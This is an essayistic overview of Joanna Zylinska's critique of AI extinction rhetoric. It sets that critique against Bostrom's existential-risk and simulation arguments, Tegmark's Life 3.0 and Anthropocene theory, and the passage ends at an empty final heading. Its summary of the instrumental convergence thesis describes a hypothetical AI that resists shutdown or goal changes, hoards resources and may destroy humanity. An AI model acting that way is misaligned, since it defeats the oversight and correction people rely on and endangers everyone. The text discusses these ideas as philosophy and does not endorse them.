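# Joanna Zylinska's critique of existential-risk and extinction rhetoric about AI

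## What Zylinska is responding to: existential risk, the Anthropocene and "Man"

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher and artist who criticises the stories that scientists, entrepreneurs and philosophers tell about artificial intelligence ending or saving humanity. She is Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice at King's College London, where she moved in 2021 after many years at Goldsmiths, University of London. The journal Widok's profile, *Joanna Zylinska*, lists her fields as digital technologies and new media, ethics, photography and art, and feminist theory shapes much of her work on them. She also translated the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 treatise on the future of technology, into English. Her critique of extinction talk appears chiefly in *The End of Man* (2018) and *AI Art* (2020).

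Zylinska argues that people who speak of humanity's end or rescue claim to speak for everyone but have in mind a white, Christian man, whom she calls "Man". She argues that their stories also draw attention away from harms that are already happening and that affect some people much more than others. Her critique connects the philosophy of existential risk with a debate in the humanities over the Anthropocene, two bodies of thought that developed largely separately.

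### The case for existential risk from AI

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

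The word "potential" widens the definition well beyond death. Bostrom's list includes "crunches", in which human life goes on but people never develop into what he calls posthumanity, and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value. A permanent halt in technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived well. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) reports broad agreement that extinction qualifies, but much less agreement on what else does.

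Bostrom's 2002 list included AI as "badly programmed superintelligence", meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He ranked it fourth among the sudden causes of extinction, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the questioner in the process. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, though he called that figure a subjective opinion.

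The idea of a runaway machine intelligence is older. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He welcomed the machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" and expected that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". The technical literature therefore included the themes of salvation, a capitalised "Man" and a man-made god half a century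 before Zylinska objected to them.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made Good's proviso about control its main subject. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the core of the argument, which rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be very intelligent in this sense and have no goal except to calculate the decimals of pi.

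The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system cannot pursue its current goal if someone switches it off or rewrites that goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire matter and energy, which help with almost any project. Even a modest goal gives little protection, because a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had really made 32.

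Even without malice, the pi machine would stop cooperating with humanity if it predicted that destroying humanity would let it calculate more decimals. Bostrom also notes that human bodies are themselves physical resources. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, summarizes the book as concluding that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one.

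Critics have replied that a machine clever enough to cover the Earth in solar panels would also be clever enough to see that it should not. But Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in finding means to an end, which does not necessarily bring moral insight. This shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, although he adds that simple goals would probably be easier to build in than humane ones. Other critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The philosopher David Chalmers lists obstacles that could prevent it, such as diminishing returns to each gain in intelligence. He concedes that nobody can rule them out, but finds it far from obvious that they will arise.

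Later versions of the argument drop the intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris explain that a narrower system might be enough if it had the wrong goal and ran something as critical as military decisions. In 2021, they judged that the control problem poses a real risk of very low probability. Developers have since given AI systems far more ways to act in the world, so that judgment is a poor guide to today's odds.

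Much of this thinking came out of a few organisations. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. The Future of Life Institute says in *Our mission* that it has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technology "away from extreme large-scale risks" through advocacy, grants and public outreach. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says in *About us* that it began in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set out to get some of Cambridge's researchers working on the survival of the species.

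### The Anthropocene and the return of "Man"

While these institutes were forming, scholars in the humanities were debating another account of humanity in danger. "Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a geological force. Suggested starting points include the first farming, the Industrial Revolution and the surge in population and energy use after 1945. In 2024, geologists voted against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch, but historians, artists and journalists had long been using the term and still do.

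The "Anthropo-" in "Anthropocene" comes from *anthropos*, Greek for human being, and the name implies that humanity as a whole altered the planet. Feminist and postcolonial theorists had already spent decades criticizing the idea of such a single human subject. Simone de Beauvoir had argued that philosophers treated man as the standard human being and woman as a departure from him. Frantz Fanon had described how colonial rule made whiteness a condition of counting as fully human. Scholars who followed them learned to ask which humans any claim about "the human" described.

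Climate science seemed to make the question irrelevant. The cultural theorist Claire Colebrook complained that after years of such theory "'man' has returned", and Zylinska quotes her words with approval. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff objected that the Anthropocene "has made man an end and origin in himself". She argued that this hides the differences among people and the history behind them, which anyone would need to understand to stop the damage.

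In a sentence such as "humans are destroying their planet", the owner of a coal company and a fisherman in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, are the same agent. Some theorists have tried to correct this by renaming the Anthropocene after a culprit, as the Capitalocene or the Plantationocene. Nicholas Mirzoeff, who writes on visual culture, dates its start to the colonisation of America and the genocide that came with it.

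Colebrook and the critic Tom Cohen also argue that once "we" discover that we are a destructive species, "we" must regroup and live on, so admitting guilt becomes a call to save the guilty. They call the result hyper-humanism. Zylinska sees in it what the theologian Catherine Keller calls an "apocalypse habit". In 2014, the official Anthropocene working group listed 29 scientists as members, one of whom was a woman. Zylinska reports the number but says it troubles her less than the way the story is told, with a wounded Man rising above the mess he has made and repairing it with technology.

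The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, himself a leading postcolonial thinker, took a different view. He argued that the findings of climate science challenge the methods postcolonial historians had developed for studying decolonisation and globalisation. There is a good case for this, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere whoever emits it, and a species can have a joint effect that its members neither intended nor caused in equal measure. The effect is real even though the blame is unequal, and Zylinska does not suggest otherwise. She treats the Anthropocene as the story of an emergency that is under way in rich and poor regions alike, though with different force.

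Bostrom takes an even more distant view of humanity. To stop readers from picturing AI as a kind of person, he asks them to imagine the space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. In the 2002 paper he grants that the world wars and the great epidemics were tragic for those who suffered them, but calls them "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The comparison of minds is sound advice about machines, and the remark about ripples is part of an argument about which disasters have permanent effects. But this distant view obscures the differences between people that Colebrook and Yusoff want to keep in view.

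### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Both camps use the word "posthuman", but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance the human body and mind, or eventually to replace them, and they call the resulting being posthuman. Bostrom, who writes in this tradition, remarks in the 2002 paper that many people want very much not to die and to have the chance of becoming posthuman. He also considers whether a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years should count as a major existential risk, since almost everyone now alive would miss it, but he leaves the question open.

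Critical posthumanists hold that the self-contained human being never existed. They argue that people become what they are through other people, animals, microbes and tools, so there is no separate human to upgrade. Zylinska draws on Donna Haraway, Karen Barad and the anthropologist Anna Tsing for this argument. Her best illustration is the physicist Stephen Hawking, an example she takes from a study by Hélène Mialet. The public knew Hawking as a pure mind, but Mialet described the computer, voice synthesiser, assistants and nurses that made his genius possible. On this reading, other great men of science depended on wives, secretaries, cleaners and laboratories in much the same way, only less visibly.

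*Calamity Theory*, a humanities critique of the existential-risk field, uses this view to criticize Bostrom directly. It argues that his posthuman would enjoy everything existential philosophers valued in human life without being mortal, embodied and dependent on others, which they thought inseparable from it. The book recommends attention to care instead. People have survived recent catastrophes by looking after one another and by using technology that helps them live together, and neither practice requires anyone to make transcending the body a priority.

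This criticism of Bostrom's ideal has force, but it does not weaken the argument about superintelligence. A machine with the wrong goal would be as dangerous to people who accept their mortality as to people who hope to escape it.

### Three questions to keep apart

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on what machines can do, what goals they end up with and how well people can control them. Bostrom's particular picture of the good future is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely or unlikely. Zylinska mostly does not discuss the probabilities, and she could be right about the existential-risk story even if the danger is grave.

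Zylinska's suspicion about who is speaking when someone invokes "humanity" is strongest when applied to claims about humanity's potential. A warning about extinction concerns everyone, whoever gives it, because extinction would kill everyone. But somebody has to say what humanity's potential is, and many people would not choose Bostrom's answer, a posthuman civilisation. The suspicion can extend beyond transhumanists. In late 2026 the Future of Life Institute was using the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promoting a Pro-Human AI Declaration, and it is fair to ask whose idea of the human these express.

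Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. For example, if the future could hold a trillion lives, each counting as much as a life today, then cutting the chance of losing that future by one in a million would be worth as much as saving a million people now. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has a reason to move money and effort from relieving present suffering to preventing extinction.

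Only evidence about budgets, press coverage and laws can settle whether money and effort have moved. The Future of Life Institute does include among its principles a reminder that people and the Earth "are being harmed right now". People can also believe in a danger without endorsing the uses that others make of it. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes a warning from the AI company Anthropic seriously, but rejects its use as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

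## The End of Man (2018): technological salvation and Bostrom's simulation argument

*The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* is 69 pages long, and AI is only one of its subjects. The events of 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, prompted Zylinska to write it for a University of Minnesota Press series of short, speculative books. She wanted to follow philosophical ideas into journalism, religion, politics and the technology industry, so she discusses best-sellers and keynote speeches more than technical papers.

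### The apocalypse habit

Zylinska hopes to break Keller's "apocalypse habit", a largely unconscious tendency to see the present as leading to a final ending. She objects that people who think this way moralise when they should be analysing who holds power. In *Interview with Benedetta Milani* (Zylinska and Milani, 2026), she describes the habit as a way of managing uncertainty by compressing a complicated process into a drama that ends in revelation. She treats it as a cultural tendency more than a prediction, so her criticism leaves open how likely any given catastrophe is.

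Her model is the Book of Revelation. When the sixth seal breaks, the sun turns black, the mountains move, and kings and slaves hide among the rocks. The New Jerusalem comes afterwards, with its river and tree of life. Keller therefore calls apocalyptic stories "absolutely optimistic" for those who believe them, though deeply pessimistic about what people can achieve within history.

Zylinska finds the same sequence in scientific papers on the Anthropocene and in popular versions of them, where soot from fossil fuels blackens the sun and rising seas threaten the Solomon Islands. She objects more to writers using biblical imagery for the remedy than for the damage. She argues that many of them expect salvation from a "secularized yet godlike elsewhere", meaning either an improved human being or another planet.

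### Upgrading humans or leaving Earth

The journalist Mark Lynas spent years destroying genetically modified crops before he changed his mind about the green movement. In *The God Species* he argues that people should manage the planet deliberately, with the help of science. Zylinska calls this argument "blandly unproblematic". But Lynas opens with the biologist Craig Venter, whose team got a synthetic genome to reproduce in 2010, and retells the experiment as a new Genesis in which Man says "Let there be life". Zylinska points out that the team had not made life from scratch, because it put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA. She also complains that Lynas refuses to consider limits on economic growth, and that his talk of godlike power hides how unequally the consequences will affect people.

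Lynas has a reply to part of this. He argues that coal plants were sometimes built in place of the nuclear plants that environmentalists got cancelled. This claim about energy supply could be true despite his grand style.

In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes investors and inventors who regard death as a "technical glitch". One of them is Ray Kurzweil, who predicts an explosion of artificial superintelligence that will merge with the human mind or even take it over. Harari concludes that "equality is out—immortality is in". Zylinska admits that he is mostly neutral about these ideas and occasionally critical, but she objects that he still pictures the human being as a self-contained creature who will one day swap worn-out organs for better parts. She may be closer to Harari than she allows, because his line about equality reads at least as much like a warning as an endorsement.

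Settling Mars is the fallback if the upgrade fails or takes too long. Stephen Hawking wrote in 2016 that humanity had no future unless it went into space, because a nuclear war or an engineered virus could wipe out life on Earth. That September, Elon Musk told a congress in Mexico that humanity could stay on Earth and eventually die out or become "a multi-planetary species". He wanted a million people on Mars within forty to one hundred years and planned to start in 2022, but no colonists left that year. Zylinska finds the old language of colonial conquest in these plans, and she calls Musk's animations of rockets piercing a soft pink atmosphere "CGI space porn".

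Hawking's argument is sounder than Zylinska's treatment of it suggests. A self-sufficient settlement elsewhere would make it less likely that one disaster could kill everybody, even if all its supporters were vain. But it would do nothing for the billions left behind. Someone who says that Mars would save "humanity" means the species, which could survive even if most living humans died, so Zylinska's suspicion of the word is useful here. She told Milani that such projects come down to powerful men trying "to save themselves alone". That description fits the search for personal immortality better than it fits Musk's colony, since Musk said its first travellers must be prepared to die.

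AI appears in the book mainly as one more means of rescue. Zylinska links it more directly to climate anxiety in *The End of Man, One More Time*, a 2018 essay for her publisher's blog. She suggests that the return of androids and cyborgs to the screen, fuelled by Silicon Valley's renewed interest in AI, is a response to climate change, dwindling resources and the loss of species. She adds that this response may be indirect and unacknowledged. She therefore gives "AI" a second meaning, "Anthropocene Imperative", the call to act on these crises while there is still time.

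She offers the link as an impression, and it would be hard to test. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, long before climate change was a common public worry, so climate anxiety is unlikely to have produced the idea. That anxiety might help explain why audiences took to the idea half a century later.

### The "White Man" and the book's title

Zylinska thinks that the populist politics of 2016 has the same structure, with strongmen offering rescue from outside the political mainstream. Some voters want a wall instead of a rocket, which she describes using Stanisław Lem's word "encystment". Lem imagined a civilisation so overwhelmed by information that it seals itself inside an artificial world. Zylinska applies the word to border walls and immigration bans, and to members of the American far right who told a reporter that they feared the "looming extinction of the white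 race". She asks whether talk of the Anthropocene has itself fed white supremacism by giving people who fear the decline of the White Man a story about extinction. She puts this as a "what if", and the evidence is thin. Trump, one of her main examples, has called climate change a hoax, so the Anthropocene story is unlikely to have driven his politics.

This fear gives the title its double meaning. "The end of man" suggests the extinction of the species, and Zylinska also uses it to mean that the white Christian man is losing his position as the main subject of history. She welcomes this second ending. In The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, an interview with the writer Leslie Carol Roberts, she says she is neither predicting nor desiring "the extinction of all white men". She wants people of other backgrounds to help tell the story of the world.

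The book contains a similar disclaimer against "men-bashing", which Zylinska backs up by discussing suicide, then the biggest killer of British men under 45. She is scathing about Hanna Rosin's *The End of Men*, which presents women as better suited to the modern service economy. Zylinska argues that Rosin treats the loss of industrial jobs as a fact of nature, although it followed from political decisions, and that she shows little compassion for the men who lost them. Zylinska adds that a world ruled by women would not guarantee a happy ending.

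### Bostrom's simulation argument

Her discussion of Nick Bostrom comes at this point, in a chapter about men and despair. Her subject is not *Superintelligence* but a 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, in which he argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. The human species will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
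3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that a technologically mature civilisation could simulate its ancestors in enough detail to make the simulated people conscious. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach maturity, and let N be the average number of such simulations that a mature civilisation runs. For each original history there are then, on average, pN simulated ones. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

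f = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred matures, so that p = 0.01, and that each mature civilisation runs a million simulations. Then pN is 10,000, and f is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. For every person in an original history, there would be ten thousand in simulations. But if each mature civilisation ran only one simulation, f would be about 0.01.

The fraction stays low only if pN is small, either because hardly any civilisation matures (the first proposition) or because mature civilisations hardly ever run simulations (the second). Otherwise, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Bostrom argues that in that case we should conclude that we are very probably simulated too, since simulated people could not tell that they were simulated. Bostrom and M. Kulczycki later found a bug in the original argument. Their 2011 paper, listed on Bostrom's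 website *The Simulation Argument*, offers two ways to repair it and keep the conclusion.

Zylinska concedes, correctly, that Bostrom does not say we live in a simulation, only that he finds the idea entirely plausible. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives it a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, and says that a person can accept the argument without believing that we live in a simulation. He remarks that people often find one of the argument's three propositions obviously true but disagree about which.

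The propositions also connect simulation with existential risk. Bostrom notes that if we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, the first proposition would become more likely and the other two less so. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the opposite would happen. Zylinska quotes the proposition about extinction but does not discuss it, which is a regrettable omission given the subject of *The End of Man*.

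### Can a mind leave its body?

Zylinska attacks the assumption Bostrom calls substrate-independence, which she describes as the belief that life is "just a set of computational processes" that any medium could carry out. She counters with the critical posthumanist view of life as a process that runs through a whole organism, or even several organisms together. Life that could be moved from a body to a computer would resemble the Christian soul. She allows that computation can happen in many media and that life might one day take a form not based on carbon, but she rejects a clean break between a living thing and the material that makes it up.

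Bostrom's assumption is about minds, not life in general, so Zylinska's wording is too broad. Her objection still matters, because if only a living body can be conscious, then nobody in a simulation has experiences, and we cannot be in one, however large N is.

Philosophers of mind have argued over the same premise, that the mind is independent of its substrate. Godfrey-Smith (2023) questions it, favouring the view that experience depends on biological processes such as electrical oscillations in neurons, where ions move across cell membranes. A computer could represent these oscillations without having any. Supporters of simulated consciousness often say that a perfect simulation of a brain and body would behave exactly like the original person, but a machine might do that and feel nothing. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) replies that some of the supporters' reasons, probably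 the main ones, are not good.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) defends the other side in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. He argues that a simulation can reproduce the pattern of activity among neurons as well as represent it, because the parts of a computer really act on one another. The simulation would not have to be perfect, since brains are noisy and a neuron can fire a fraction of a second late without harm. Chalmers also imagines gradually replacing neurons while preserving the overall pattern. If people still behaved normally and never reported that their experiences were fading, he would count this against the idea that consciousness needs particular biological processes.

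Chalmers accepts that the biological view could be correct, but denies that this is enough to dismiss the simulation hypothesis. A sceptic might give a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that anyone would create many of them. If the two are independent, there is still a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. The sceptic could choose lower figures, but Zylinska gives no argument that would reduce them to zero, and she mostly states the critical posthumanist view without defending it.

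### Who finds the simulation reassuring?

Zylinska also objects to the simulation idea on political grounds. Musk and Sam Altman, then chairman of OpenAI, had both taken it up. She thinks it comforts the rich and powerful because it lets them believe that things will change "while also staying the same", with the same people in charge. Bostrom had written that posthumans running a simulation would be "like gods" to the people inside it, and she identifies these gods with Silicon Valley's billionaires, who already think of themselves as a higher kind of human.

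Zylinska does not quote Musk or Altman on why the simulation idea attracts them. Even if she is right about its appeal, that would not show that the idea is false, since a comforting belief can be true. It is also not obvious that the idea is comforting, because a billionaire in a simulation has no control over the computer that runs it. Bostrom suggests that simulators might shut down civilisations that begin to use too much computing power, which gives the owners of data centres more reason to worry than most people. He advises people to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals, much as they would if the world were not simulated.

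She also reports the suggestion that the universe looks simulated because it breaks up into particles, like a pixelated video game. This suggestion comes from a newspaper article and plays no part in Bostrom's argument. He considers it very wasteful to simulate a whole universe on a uniform grid and expects simulators to fill in details only when someone looks.

None of this bears on the case for existential risk from AI, since a superintelligence could destroy humanity without being conscious.

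### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska also takes the name of her alternative, "counter-apocalypse", from Keller, who wrote that it is consciously a kind of apocalypticism but tries to "interrupt the habit". Zylinska accordingly parodies the end of the world as an Armageddon for the White Man, while taking the damage to the planet seriously. She starts from the critical posthumanist idea that people are formed through their relations with others.

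Her main example comes from Anna Tsing's study of people who gather matsutake, a wild mushroom prized in Japan. The pickers in Oregon's forests include immigrants from Cambodia and Laos and white Americans who have left regular employment by choice or through bad luck. Tsing calls their condition precarity, "life without the promise of stability", and argues that it is now the general condition of life. The mushrooms also live precariously, in networks of fungi and tree roots.

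Zylinska also draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that everyone is vulnerable but political circumstances make some people far more vulnerable than others. On this view, anyone who meets a person whose life is in danger has to justify their own relative safety. Zylinska includes unemployed men among the people whose vulnerability should concern us. She hopes for what Tsing calls a "good-enough" world, which is always imperfect and under revision. Tsing warns that we cannot hope for harmony once we count pests and diseases among our fellow creatures.

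Zylinska makes the same case in *Exit Man*, a six-minute film of black-and-white photographs that accompanies the book. The images come from what she calls a "local museum of the Anthropocene" and include toy animals, old skulls and a sign announcing that "the lifestyle you ordered is currently out of stock". She avoids the usual pictures of climate change, such as a polar bear on melting ice, because she thinks spectacular images tend to pacify viewers. A distorted voiceover asks what kinds of coexistence we want if unbridled progress is no longer possible.

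Zylinska describes her ethics as one "in which we are not told what to do" but face a call to responsibility. People have to notice the distinctions they draw between lives that matter and lives that do not, answer for those distinctions, and try to make relations fairer. She does not mean that we should simply be nice or welcome every encounter, since cancer cells are also living things. Her ethics gives a government some guidance about whom to listen to, but hardly any about how to divide a budget between flood defences and AI safety research. She is a little more practical in The Believer, where she supports citizens' assemblies and says that individual action is not enough without change by states and at the global level.

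Zylinska's refusal to lay down rules makes sense for harms that people can learn from and repair, but extinction would leave nobody to do either. Anyone who wants worlds that stay open to revision therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction, though Zylinska does not develop this point.

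## AI Art (2020): superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute and climate change

Zylinska's *AI Art* (2020) is mostly about robot painters, portraits made by neural networks, and the badly paid workers who label photographs for image-recognition systems. Its first three chapters deal with superintelligence, AI ethics and extinction because she wanted to place this art within the wider argument about AI. She says she is no technophobe and is intrigued by AI's possibilities, but she distrusts the claims that developers, investors and commentators make for it.

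One of her illustrations shows a Google installation at the Barbican in London, which mapped the associations people make between words. When she typed in "intelligence", the word drifted across the screen, then swerved towards "he".

### Takeover stories and people with tools

Zylinska discussed Bostrom's simulation argument in *The End of Man*. In *AI Art* she turns to his *Superintelligence*, which she summarises in a paragraph. She presents Bostrom as going further than Ray Kurzweil's idea of a merger of humans and machines. Bostrom found this "singularity" imprecise and too utopian, and wrote instead of an intelligence explosion that would "swoosh right by" humanity. She also quotes his remark that this is probably the last challenge humanity will ever face.

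The summary is accurate but omits the reasoning behind the drama. Zylinska does not mention why a machine with an indifferent goal would resist being switched off or gather resources. Bostrom's case depends on those steps, and a reader who knew only her account might think he had inferred catastrophe from the machine's power alone.

She then discusses popular entertainment, including HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a killer robot dog from the television series *Black Mirror*. In such stories "they" take our jobs, conquer our habitat and finally kill us. Zylinska argues that these stories all assume a human who exists apart from technology and is always at war with it. In her view no such human has ever existed, because people became human through using tools, from flint stones onwards.

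This is persuasive as history, but it does not refute Bostrom's argument. People who have always lived with tools can still lose control of one, and depending on a tool can make its failure more dangerous, as with a pacemaker. Zylinska's view of human beings may even make the danger easier to understand, since a society that had grown together with its machines would find it very hard to turn them off.

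Her complaint fits the films better, and some of the people she criticises share it. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes fun of newspaper articles that illustrate AI risk with an armed robot. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, explains that a machine would need only great competence, a goal that conflicts with ours and an internet connection to be a threat. It would not have to be conscious or evil, or have a body. He compares humanity to ants whose anthill is flooded by an engineer who has nothing against them but wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

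Zylinska also allows that a machine's intelligence might exceed ours and take a form that people would not recognise as intelligence. She notes that people made this mistake about octopuses. Bostrom similarly warns against picturing AI as a kind of person. Zylinska concludes that moral theories designed for rational human individuals will not fit AI, whereas Bostrom takes the strangeness of machine minds as a reason not to count on them to want what we want.

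### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University and the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Zylinska draws on his scepticism and takes the joke as a call for restraint in how people talk about AI. She adds that she is not asking anyone to stop being critical.

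Ng is an odd ally for Zylinska, who asks throughout the book who pays for AI and whose interests the stories about it serve. Ng was hardly neutral. He told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk might be a harmful distraction that could slow the field down. Tegmark also reports that Ng does care about safety, but puts short-term problems first because he expects human-level AI to take longer.

Zylinska then attributes other people's opinions to Tegmark, who only reports them. Tegmark describes several camps. "Digital utopians" such as Google's co-founder Larry Page welcome superhuman AI and mostly think human-level AI could arrive within twenty to a hundred years. "Techno-skeptics" such as Ng think that superhuman AI is centuries away and that worrying about it now is silly. Tegmark belongs to what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, whose members think such AI could well arrive this century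 and want safety research to start now.

Zylinska attributes to Tegmark the claim that worrying now would distract from current research, but this is Ng's view. She also says Tegmark believes that engineers will have found a solution by the time human-level AI arrives. He hopes so, but he writes that nobody can guarantee a good outcome. He warns that some of the safety problems may take decades to solve, so researchers should not leave them until the night before "some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch the machine on. Zylinska also writes that Tegmark reports most AI researchers as dismissing the danger. He says this only of the utopians and the sceptics, and he calls the concerns of Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, "rather mainstream".

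Zylinska's summary of Tegmark's book is imprecise, although a reviewer for the art journal Burlington Contemporary praised the "surgical precision" of *AI Art*. The error affects her argument. She contrasts her belief that discussion of AI "could not be more timely" with the complacency she finds in the book, but Tegmark wrote it to start such a discussion, which he calls the most important conversation of our time. Their disagreement is about what that conversation should cover.

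### Whose goals, and who enforces them?

Zylinska makes a better objection to the idea of aligning AI with human goals. She points out that over the centuries humans have not aligned their goals with one another, even on the value of life, and have built political systems that treat some lives as worth more than others. She thinks many "well-meaning AI thinkers" overlook this. Tegmark's definition of friendly AI as superintelligence whose goals "are aligned with ours" does leave out this disagreement among humans.

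Alignment researchers can reply that they are working on a different problem, how to make a machine reliably pursue any goal that people choose. They do not need to settle every moral dispute first, since almost everyone would like a machine not to kill them. This is a good answer about extinction, but it leaves open who would give an obedient superintelligence its orders. A company could solve the technical problem and sell the result to a dictator. Tegmark himself warns of a surveillance state so powerful that nobody could ever overthrow it, and he asks his readers what kind of future they want and who should be in charge.

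Zylinska would leave many of the problems of "AI ethics" to lawmakers. She says that companies hire moral philosophers and advertise their values while trying to avoid national laws, and she calls this use of ethics a "smokescreen". She finds "old-school" regulation more practical. Such regulation can bind a company whatever values it professes. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar case to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because someone held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

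But regulators have to know what to test for and whether a system that behaves well in a test will behave well afterwards. Safety researchers study both questions, so Zylinska's remedy depends on a field she treats coolly.

### AI research as a "displacement activity"

The third chapter of *AI Art* returns to Zylinska's "Anthropocene Imperative" of 2018, the call to act on planetary crises in time. She now writes that Silicon Valley "fails spectacularly" to respond. She thinks many of its researchers and investors treat extinction as a technical problem and hope to reverse it with AI. She calls AI research "hydrophobic", meaning that it avoids the physical world that computers depend on. She cites a 2016 report in *The Guardian* that rising seas could flood the headquarters of Facebook and Google.

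In the middle of this attack, Zylinska concedes that even if there is nothing to worry about right now, this "does not mean that intelligent machines will not eventually pose a threat" to the species. She therefore accepts that the danger may be real, but objects to the priority people give it.

Zylinska argues that the "direction, tenor and focus" of AI researchers' work make it "look like a displacement activity", though she says she is not accusing them of denying climate change. Biologists use "displacement activity" for an irrelevant action by an animal torn between two impulses, such as a bird pecking at the ground in the middle of a fight. On this view, work on AI occupies talented people while climate change continues.

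Zylinska's main evidence is Tegmark's account of the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute, held at his house on 15 March 2014 with about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area. They broadly agreed that they should pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but that their first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. She also quotes Tegmark's remark that climate change "might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years", whereas many experts expect AI to have a greater impact within decades and perhaps help to limit climate change. She answers that climate change is already doing harm, while talk of AI threats is "mainly speculation". She concludes that AI researchers prefer to look away from climate change, and suggests they find their computer games more fun.

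Zylinska is right about the climate. Tegmark's timescale for climate change was poor even in 2017, and his hope that AI will help relies on the kind of technological rescue she had criticised in *The End of Man*.

The meeting is weak evidence of displacement, because the group named climate change as a subject that deserved attention. Choosing to work on one problem does not mean denying the others. The group also had a good reason to choose AI safety, because the field was neglected. According to Tegmark, a handful of independent thinkers had been doing most of the work, and many worried AI researchers kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. Thirty people could hope to change that, whereas they would have made little difference to climate policy. Within a year the institute had brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, and more than eight thousand people eventually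 signed the resulting open letter.

Zylinska also says that Tegmark uses the comparison with climate change to justify the meeting's decision. In *Life 3.0*, the comparison appears in a footnote to his later claim about the most important conversation of our time. Her reading is only slightly unfair to him, because he has given much the same answer in an interview about the institute's priorities. The whole footnote would have supported her argument better than the part she quotes, since Tegmark goes on to say that AI will have a greater overall impact than war, poverty and social justice issues.

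A bigger problem is that Zylinska's claim is about AI research and its investors, but her evidence is a meeting of people who wanted to make AI safe. In 2014 most AI engineers were trying to make their systems work better, and few were working on what she calls "combatting robots". She says that most investors thought this more urgent than combatting climate change, but gives no figures. To show that it drew people or money away from climate work, she would need evidence that they would otherwise have gone there.

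It is easier to defend the more modest claim that enthusiasm for AI can make technology look like the natural answer to everything, including problems that require people to consume less. Zylinska's example is *The Climate Clock*, by a Montreal studio that lists Google among its partners. When she was writing, the clock showed 14 years until warming reached 1.5°C and 27 years until 2°C. She thinks these neat digits soothe viewers by suggesting that there is still plenty of time. Others may find a countdown alarming, and she offers no evidence about how viewers reacted.

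People can also worry about AI and the climate together. In July 2026, Guterres called for global governance of AI and urged AI companies to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030 (L'Orient Today, *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future*, 2026).

### The "strangely unified 'we'"

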